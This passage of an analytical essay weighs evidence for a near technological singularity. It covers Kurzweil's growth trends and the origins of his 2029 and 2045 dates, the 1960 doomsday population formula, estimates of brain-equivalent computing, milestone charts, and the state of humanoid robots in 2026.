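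Suppose a laboratory announces that its current model will run the development of the next one, and that the next will run the development of the one after. Outside evaluators record how much the staff contribute. With spending on chips held level, the second round produces a larger improvement than the first, in less time and with less work from the staff. This result would be evidence that the singularity is near. Someone who gave it a 50% chance if Good's intelligence explosion was near, and a 5% chance if it was not, should raise their probability that the explosion is near from 20% to 71%. If the experiment fails to produce this result, they should lower it to about 12%.

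## Do long-run trends in technology point to a date?

Kurzweil bases his case for a near singularity on long-run trends rather than any one invention. He plots technical progress over decades, and in some charts over billions of years, then extends the trend to get dates. Since 1999 he has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and since 2005 he has given about 2045 for the singularity. He kept both dates in his 2024 book. A century-long trend is harder to cherry-pick than recent news, but whether it yields a date depends on what he plots and the kind of curve it follows.

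### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology continues biological evolution and speeds up for the same reason: each stage produces better methods, which help produce the next stage. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them, which speeds up progress further.

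His best data are on how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation. He plotted this for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a graph, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate was also growing exponentially.

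Moore's law covers only the end of that record. Before integrated circuits, engineers built computers from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, and finally separate transistors. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. When one levels off, engineers move to another, and the overall trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

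The simplest S-curve is the logistic, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When x reaches 1% of the ceiling, an exponential that started out with it is only 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% higher, and at 50% it is twice as high. Historical data often have errors of 10% or so, so someone who saw only the first tenth of an S-curve couldn't tell it from an exponential. They couldn't locate the ceiling either, since one ten times higher would fit the same points. The curve takes only a little over three of its original doubling times to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%.

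A long exponential record in one technology does not show that the growth will continue. Kurzweil's forecast depends on the next technology arriving on time, and his evidence is that this has already happened four times in computing. It hasn't happened in air travel. Airliners got steadily faster until the first big jets of the late 1950s, and today's fly at about the same speed. Concorde was the obvious successor, but airlines retired it in 2003. Computing fits Kurzweil's law well partly because people chose it as an example for having kept improving.

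Kurzweil's later numbers allow a test of the double exponential. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. The formula Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The two calculations may not use the same kinds of machine, but a twentyfold gap is too large to ignore. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has lengthened since 2001, whereas a double exponential requires it to shorten.

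### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The 2029 date combines forecasts about hardware and software. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. That left a few years before 2029 for a computer to pass a demanding Turing test, which requires that judges be unable to tell its typed conversation from a person's.

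Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by choosing a level of computing power and projecting when the trend would reach it. He estimated the computing power of all human brains together at about 10^26 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, which Kurzweil judged enough to transform human life.

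The curve does not change in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity. If he had chosen a millionfold increase as the threshold instead of a billionfold one, annual doubling would have put the singularity ten years earlier. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In his 2024 book, the increase by 2045 is "many millions-fold". The multiplier has shrunk by a factor of hundreds or more while the date has stayed the same, so the date does not seem to depend very closely on the arithmetic.

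His broader claim, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, is harder to test because progress in general, unlike calculations per dollar, has no unit. On that basis he calculated in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A person born in the 1880s who lived into the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Doubling every decade would mean that change over the following eighty years was 256 times as fast, but testing that requires specifying what to count.

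### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, which has the solution x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting value. This is finite at every time t, and so is a double exponential. Kurzweil accepts this. He wrote in an email that such a trend "does not reach a mathematical singularity but it does reach fantastic levels eventually"; Kevin Drum published the email in *The Singularity* (2005), a post for the *Washington Monthly*. Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for change too great for us to comprehend with our present intelligence.

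The standard form of hyperbolic growth is dx/dt = kx^(1+e), where e now stands for any number above zero, so that the percentage rate rises with x. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

1/x^e = 1/x0^e − ekt.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(ekx0^e), when x becomes infinite. Since kx0^e is the initial growth rate, the time remaining is 1 divided by the product of e and that rate. With an initial growth rate of 2% a year, x becomes infinite after 50 years if e is 1, and after 500 years if e is 0.1. If e is 0, x never becomes infinite. A small error in e can therefore move the date by centuries.

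In Kurzweil's basic model, e is exactly zero. He assumes that computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Computing power then grows exponentially, and he gets the double exponential by adding spending that also grows exponentially. But if each advance makes the next one slightly harder to find, e is below zero, and without the extra spending, growth is slower than exponential. If each advance makes the next one slightly easier to find, e is above zero, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. His data on computing can't distinguish such small differences in e.

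Readers easily mistake exponential growth for hyperbolic growth. *Appendix L*, a supplement to a book by the historian Michael Bess, objects that Kurzweil's rate of progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on", which soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and the growth would be hyperbolic. But if the rate doubles every decade from 2000, the first twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate takes 12.5 years, the next takes 6.6, and the two after that take 4.5 and 3.4. These intervals keep shrinking, but their total has no limit, so the curve doesn't point to a final date. Bess is right that no such growth can go on for ever. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain access to matter only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Kurzweil replies that physical limits won't matter this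 century.

### The population formula that ends in November 2026

One well-known hyperbolic curve goes to infinity next month. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the title a public-relations masterpiece. The choice of a Friday the thirteenth was partly a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

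The reasoning behind the curve was serious. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food, and their numbers follow an S-curve. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. More people might find better ways to live, and so the growth rate might rise with the population. They wrote this as dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k), which is the hyperbolic equation with 1/k in place of e. They then fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which gives

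N = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99.

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The typical error was only about 7%, over a period that included the Black Death and the industrial revolution. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the final date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does worse when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

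The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with rounded United Nations estimates. The real growth rate in the first row is an average for 1960 to 1965.

| Year | Formula: population | Real population | Formula: growth per year | Real growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

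In early October 2026, the formula gives well over a trillion people. The real number is a little over 8 billion.

For more than thirty years the prediction seemed on track. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the escape from doomsday at around 2000. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% and then begun to fall, while the formula required it to rise. The title of *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay that describes itself as very speculative, places the end of the trend in the year the paper appeared. Population stayed ahead of the curve for decades after the growth rate peaked because it had been growing faster than the formula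 required. The growth rate is therefore the better measure to watch for signs of a singularity in a hyperbolic trend, since it can start to fall long before the total drops behind the curve.

*End of the world in 2026?* says the model failed because it left out finite resources. That explains why the curve had to fail at some point, but not why it failed when it did. Growth slowed while the world's food supply per person was rising, and it slowed earliest in rich countries. A better explanation is that technology kept raising productivity, but people stopped using the gains to raise more children. As they became richer and better educated, and as fewer of their children died, they chose smaller families.

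The formula was also bound to fail for biological reasons. Growth of 14% a year would need at least 140 births per 1,000 people, but even the highest national birth rates have been only about 50. Von Foerster and his colleagues hoped that people would stop the process, and suggested that governments aim for families of just over two children. The world average has since fallen close to that, mostly through private decisions.

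The good fit did not establish the date either. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that moving doomsday to around 2100 and changing k to 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit. Hyperbolic curves fitted to world economic output have the same problem. Two thousand years of data did not show which link in the feedback would fail, and the researchers would have needed to study how families make decisions to find out.

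### Hardware as powerful as a brain

No such human decision directly limits computing power, and forecasters have long compared it with the power of the brain. Moravec started from the retina, because programs that detect edges and movement do a similar job. He estimated how much computing those programs need and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^13 calculations per second in 1988. He raised the estimate to about 10^14 a decade later. Kurzweil's 2001 essay used a simpler method, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the main methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He took 10^13 to 10^17 as a plausible range for simulating what neurons do, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough for human-level performance, and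 put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

Kurzweil argued that such disagreements hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for a large error. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, a tenfold error shifts the date by about four and a half years. That matters little in a century-long forecast, but the range from 10^13 to 10^17 shifts the date by nearly eighteen years, which is longer than the period in which a singularity would count as near.

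Hardware has already reached most of these estimates, though it is behind Kurzweil's schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. A graphics card that Nvidia launched at $999 in 2025 does about 6 × 10^13 in ordinary arithmetic. Its advertised maximum, using the lowest-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, is just under 2 × 10^15, which is about a tenth of what he predicted but near Carlsmith's central estimate. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, reaches about 10^15 at a precision suitable for training AI. At that speed, the 550,000 chips that Wissner-Gross credits to xAI would provide about 5 × 10^20, enough for roughly half a million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate.

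Hardware equal to the brain's has not settled the argument about human-level AI. Kurzweil never claimed it would be enough, and in his 2001 essay he called it "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain, and in 2005 he forecast a detailed understanding of how all its regions work within two decades. Neuroscientists are nowhere near that, and the language models of the 2020s came from training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text rather than from copying the brain's design.

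But cheap hardware did help people find that software, which gives Kurzweil a stronger argument than parity does. In his 2024 book, he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network, in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that stacking several layers of artificial neurons would overcome the network's weaknesses. Rosenblatt had not tried it, and for decades networks with many layers needed more computing power than anyone could afford. Kurzweil calculates that computing power per dollar grew 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. The once impractical idea became the basis of modern AI, so better hardware can lead to better software by letting researchers try more things.

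The date when a computer matches a brain's computing power has no special significance in this argument. Matching a brain provides the power needed to *run* a mind, but finding the software requires enough power to *train* one, possibly many times. A brain that performs 10^15 calculations per second performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, roughly twenty times as many, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. GPT-4 could write passable essays in dozens of languages, but it could not do most jobs that a thirty-year-old can learn. Either its training used calculations much less efficiently than a brain does, or a brain does more useful work than these estimates assume. A brain may also need much less training because evolution has already shaped it. We cannot tell from a graph of computing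 power which explanation is right or how long the gap will take to close.

### Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's most ambitious charts go back to the beginning of life. He lists events such as the first cells, the first mammals, *Homo sapiens*, writing and the computer. For each event, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so every step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with intervals of billions of years at one end and a few years at the other.

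Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to 2005 and found that inventions of the greatest importance should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly made the general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). A scale that counts years before the present, with equal space for each factor of ten, gives each recent year more space than each distant one, so a straight line drawn down it will always run towards "now". By Kelly's reasoning, anyone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was imminent.

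Suppose a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line when plotted against the events' ages. To get this line, the historian only had to choose events closer together as they approached the present. A historian in 1800 who did the same would get the same line, ending in 1800.

Kelly is less careful when he treats the straight line as exponential growth, which would be curved on a graph with two logarithmic axes. A straight line on which the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time remaining shows hyperbolic growth, and its singularity falls on whatever date the person drawing the graph chose as zero. Only recent events could show which date fits better, because counting back from 2045 instead of 2005 adds forty years to each event's age, which makes no visible difference for an event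 10,000 years ago.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that nobody should extend the line on the milestone chart. He said the chart shows only that evolution and technology have accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it also means that the milestone charts provide no date and that the 2045 date depends on the computing trend.

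Critics doubt that the charts show acceleration, arguing that the people who made them chose steps that lead towards humans. The biologist PZ Myers objected to counting mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. He pointed out that anyone could divide up the ancestry of cows in the same way, and that cows would have kept pace with humans for most of the chart.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil responds to the charge that he picked events to suit himself. He combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This rules out the possibility that one author's taste produced the trend, but not a bias shared by all fifteen lists. Their compilers all lived in roughly the same period and had far better records of recent centuries than of the remote past.

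The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar series of shrinking intervals, converging on about 2040, but warned that the pattern may only reflect how human memory works. If someone gives roughly equal space to the last ten years, the last hundred and the last thousand, events will seem to speed up towards the present. If memory explains the pattern, the charts would look much the same whether or not a singularity was near, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

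Theodore Modis, a physicist, merged Kurzweil's lists into 28 milestones and later checked whether the trend had continued. In 2021 he wrote that the exponential trend implied five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet, but he counted none. Modis thinks the growth of complexity is following an S-curve and has already begun to slow.

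His count is open to dispute. Smartphones and gene editing might qualify, and he was writing before chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people. Historians might also need decades to recognise a milestone. But for the trend to hold, the next few milestones had to come faster than the first five, so adding AI to the list would not be enough to match the trend.

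## What do humanoid robots show?

Computers can't dig ore, wire a factory or build a power station, however fast they are. People who expect AI to transform the physical economy therefore watch humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Because people designed homes, tools and factories for human bodies, a good enough humanoid could take over manual jobs in existing workplaces.

### Machines that build machines

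If robots could do all the work of making more robots, including mining the metals, making the chips and generating the electricity, their numbers could grow without waiting for more human workers. Researchers at Forethought call this an industrial explosion. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

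Davidson and MacAskill think the argument for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that industry can grow by copying what already works. Twice as many mines, factories and robots should produce about twice as much, but twice as many AI researchers may not make twice as many discoveries.

In a later interview for Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder estimated the speed of such a loop from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He found that if labour were free, a self-replicating economy could double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. His estimate assumes that robots can supply this free labour, so it isn't evidence that they will.

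For the loop to grow, a robot must do more work in its lifetime than it takes to make another one. Suppose that making a robot takes 6,000 hours of robot labour, from mining to final testing, and that a robot works 6,000 hours a year. A robot that lasts five years can build five others, and the number of robots more than doubles each year. But if robots wear out after a month, each builds only a twelfth of another one, and the loop dies out even if they have the skill to do every step.

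Even doubling every year would only be exponential growth. A singularity in the economists' sense would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, perhaps because the robots also designed better robots and factories.

Tesla plans to build its humanoid, Optimus, on the scale such a loop would need. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a production line in Fremont, California, sized for a million robots a year, and a plant under construction in Texas, where Musk's long-term target is ten million a year. Ten years at the Texas target would produce about one robot for every 80 people in the world.

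### How engineers control the robots

Humanoids mostly learn to walk in simulation. Engineers run thousands of software copies of the robot in a program that imitates physics, which can give it years of practice in a few hours. A neural network controls each copy and receives a score for moving forward without falling, and training adjusts the network to raise the score. The engineers vary the friction, the robot's weight and the pushes it receives so that the network can also control a real robot.

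The method works much less well for hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Handling an object depends on tiny changes in its shape and on friction from microscopic roughness, which nobody can measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A network can therefore perform perfectly in simulation and fail with real objects.

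Many companies use vision-language-action models to make robots handle objects. These are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output commands for the robot's motors. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, started as a model trained on pictures and text from the web. Google DeepMind divided each component of a robot arm's movement into 256 levels and trained the model to output these levels as it would output words. The model could then use what it had learned from the web to follow some instructions that never appeared in its robot training. Helix, a 2025 system from the American company Figure, uses two networks. A large one interprets the scene several times a second, and a small one sends the motors 200 commands a second.

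These models learn mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whose account Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, says that people typically record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson estimates from videos that the robots are precise to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels and T-shirts, which may be why so many company videos show robots doing laundry.

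Remote operators also help robots that are already at work. One operator can look after many robots if each needs help for only a few minutes a day. But a robot that someone controls all day saves no labour, though it may allow the work to move to a place where wages are lower.

### Faster than any runner

Robots' legs have improved very quickly. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Fourteen of the 20 teams failed to finish, and even the winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took more than two hours and 40 minutes, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout.

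A year later, more than 100 teams took part. Flash, a robot from the phone maker Honor, steered itself round the course in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than three times as fast as the previous winner and almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it by remote control. The organisers multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, which raised its time to just under 58 minutes. About 40% of the robots steered themselves, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

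Robots also beat human sprint records at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. A Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final*, 2026).

Cars and motorcycles have been faster than runners for more than a century, so speed alone is weak evidence of whether machines can replace people. A running robot repeats one movement thousands of times along a course that people have marked out and cleared. It doesn't have to pick anything up, and helpers can step in when something goes wrong. The robot Flash crashed into a railing near the end, and people helped it back up. Another robot fell near the start and kept running with packing tape holding its upper body together. In a factory, each of those accidents would have stopped the line until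 somebody came.

Still, a threefold gain in one year shows how fast engineers can improve a skill once robots have a good way to practise it. If somebody found an equally good way for them to practise using their hands, robots might get better at useful work just as abruptly.

### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The table below covers the five largest suppliers, using figures from ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). All five are Chinese, and together they shipped 85% of the third-quarter total. Each company's unit number is its share multiplied by 16,000, so it is slightly low because the actual total was higher.

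| Maker | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Robots (approx.) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 4,600 | Guiding and serving visitors; some factory loading and assembly |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 4,200 | Research, education, entertainment |
| UBTech | 19.8% | 3,200 | Reception, guiding, exhibitions; a separate model for factories |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | 850 | Software development, education, robot competitions |
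| Galbot | 5.0% | 800 | Shops and pharmacies |

Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 robots, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies alone. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), from China Economic Net, the head of another industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China. The groups probably disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Galbot's robots, for example, roll on wheels. By any of these counts, the industry is still small. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed more than 500,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms that stay in one place.

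Humanoid robots are now limited more by what they can do than by their price. Unitree launched a small humanoid, the R1, at $5,900 in 2025. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly two billion yuan (about $300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so its robots sold for an average of at most about $30,000 each. In a rich country, a robot at that price would pay for itself within a year or so if it could do a full-time job. If today's humanoids could do such jobs, factories would be buying most of them, but Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Factory and warehouse projects are mostly still trials, though Counterpoint expects clearer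 growth there in the first half of 2027.

A few companies have published figures on industrial work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they placed more than 90,000 metal parts in a fixture for welding. That averages about 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of the parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. A robot that placed exactly 99% correctly would misplace about seven parts per shift, and it would have to notice and fix each mistake itself to meet the second target.

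Agility Robotics reported the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia, about 200 a day since the contract began in 2024. Specialised machines do far more. Legless machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted over 100 million packages in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people help them when they have trouble.

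Homes are harder still. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot, and Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. 1X has said NEO will do more by itself as it collects data from customers' homes.

Tesla began making Optimus on the Fremont line in October 2026, but it hasn't disclosed the price or how many it has built. Musk told investors that month that he expected deliveries to outside customers to start around the end of 2027. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability all needed more work first, and that Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. A robot that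 wore out that quickly could not come close to doing the work needed to replace itself.

### Why hands are so hard

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving how animals sense and move, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and only seems difficult to us because we are not very good at it.

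Events in 2026 fit the paradox. AI systems solve research problems in mathematics while Tesla's engineers struggle to build a robotic hand. But the paradox describes past machines and doesn't set a permanent limit. Computers once could not recognise objects in photographs, which children do easily, but neural networks now do it routinely.

In September 2025, Brooks called the belief that humanoids will match human workers at manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He was responding to claims such as Musk's that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

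Brooks starts with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all succeeded by learning from huge amounts of data. Each depended on ways of recording and preparing the data that people had already developed. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, which Brooks thinks is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those sensors detect.

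Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she could still light the match without feeling in her fingertips. She was also using habits she had learned with touch, and a machine that never had touch might learn different ones.

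One reader of the essay objected that language models had mastered language without any experience of the things it describes, which many experts had thought impossible. Brooks admits that this success surprised him. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors to make up for a lack of touch. Brooks replied that he had no objection to that and was arguing only against learning from ordinary video. That is a much narrower claim than "pure fantasy thinking", because a company can change its sensors. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new hand from an AgiBot spin-off with touch sensing over its whole surface. Whether the hand lasts in a factory and whether a network can learn to use all that information are separate questions.

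Some evidence also counts against the narrower claim. Holson had proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household tasks that an eight-year-old can do. In December 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made a peanut-butter sandwich, used a key and turned a sock inside out, among other tasks inspired by his list. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch. After training on each task, they succeeded in about half of their attempts. The result suggests that robots can do more using video and joint positions than Brooks expected, but that success rate is still too low for a useful household helper.

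Brooks has also founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids are coming. Like Musk, he has a financial stake in the debate, but he stands to gain if investors lose interest in humanoids.

His warning about safety has fared better. Today's humanoids stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs very quickly, and if one falls, a metal leg can hit a bystander hard. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so children may be safe beside a small one but not beside an adult-size one. Brooks advises keeping three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A reader who appears to work for Agility replied that robots can work behind barriers, as industrial robots do, and that a version safe enough to work without them was about two years away. Barriers would protect people, but they remove much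 of the reason for giving a robot a human shape, which was to let it work where people do.

### The shortage of data

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually but doubts they will come soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data. He wrote that at that rate, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

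The number illustrates the size of the gap and is not a forecast, because companies can collect data faster. In November 2025, Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data from people and machines handling objects. If the largest collection doubled every year from there, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about twelve years, a little after 2036. To collect data faster, Musk plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of Tesla's Optimus robots practise tasks in what he calls an Optimus Academy. If they all practised day and night, they would collect that much data in five to ten years.

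But the data must also be varied. A thousand robots folding the same towel learn little more than one robot does. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which could supply variety, but computers can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Goldberg suggests starting with robots that do a narrow job well enough for customers to pay for them, and using the data from that work to teach them related jobs. Robots may also need much less data than language models. Children learn to tie their shoelaces with far less than 100,000 years of practice, though evolution has given them a head start.

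### From one success to a day's work

Small errors compound over long tasks. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher can easily take 50 steps.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
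| 99.99% | 99.5% |

A robot can also improve its chances by noticing and correcting its mistakes. If it succeeds at 99% of steps and recovers from nine out of ten failures, it does as well as a robot that succeeds at 99.9% of steps. It can pick up a towel that slips, but it can't undo breaking a glass.

A video shows one attempt, and the viewer can't tell how many failures came before it or whether somebody was controlling the robot. Musk told investors that many rival robots only run scripted routines that would fail in the real world. He is probably right, but at Tesla's own showcase in October 2024, people remotely helped the Optimus robots that chatted with guests and served drinks. In a useful test, outsiders would choose the room and the objects on the day, and the results would include every attempt and every human intervention.

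In November 2025, Li Chao of the National Development and Reform Commission, the Chinese government's planning agency, also warned of the risk of a bubble. More than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, and Li said that very similar products could flood the market. Unitree's net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 387 million yuan, more than three times that of a year earlier, according to Global Times. But a company can profit from selling robots to laboratories and entertainers without replacing any factory workers. A crash would not show that the technology had failed either, since Britain's railways kept running after their share prices collapsed in the 1840s.

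### A better measure than shipments

Good's intelligence explosion does not need robots, because AI systems could design their successors inside data centres that people built and maintained. If Moravec was right, machines would probably be able to do this while they were still clumsy. Slow progress in robotics is therefore almost no evidence against a singularity in software. Better motors, cheap batteries and heavy investment would probably have produced agile robots whether or not a singularity was near, so those robots are almost no evidence for one.

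The economists' singularity is different because physical output can't keep accelerating for long if people still have to do an essential part of the work. The number of people can't double every year. AI that directed human workers might raise output for a while, but further growth would need machines that could replace them. The poor state of robot hands in 2026 is good evidence against explosive growth in the next two or three years, and weaker evidence against it by 2036.

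Shipments are a poor measure of progress because a robot that greets visitors counts as much as one that builds engines. City News Service reports that AgiBot has proposed a unit called the "Worken" to measure a robot's effective work. Measuring work is a good idea, but someone other than the robot's seller should do it.

The most useful measure of the physical growth loop is the share of the work of making robots that robots do, counted across the whole supply chain, including mines, chips, electricity and repairs. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without anyone present. This did not lead to explosive growth, because people still did much of the work of supplying the parts and the factories.

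Automating the last few percent of the work of making robots raises output the most. If the number of human workers and the total work needed per robot stay the same, the workers can make twice as many robots as they could alone when robots do half the work, ten times as many when robots do 90%, and a hundred times as many when robots do 99%. A rise from 90% to 99% over a few years, in independently checked figures, would be strong evidence that robots were getting close to making more robots without human workers.

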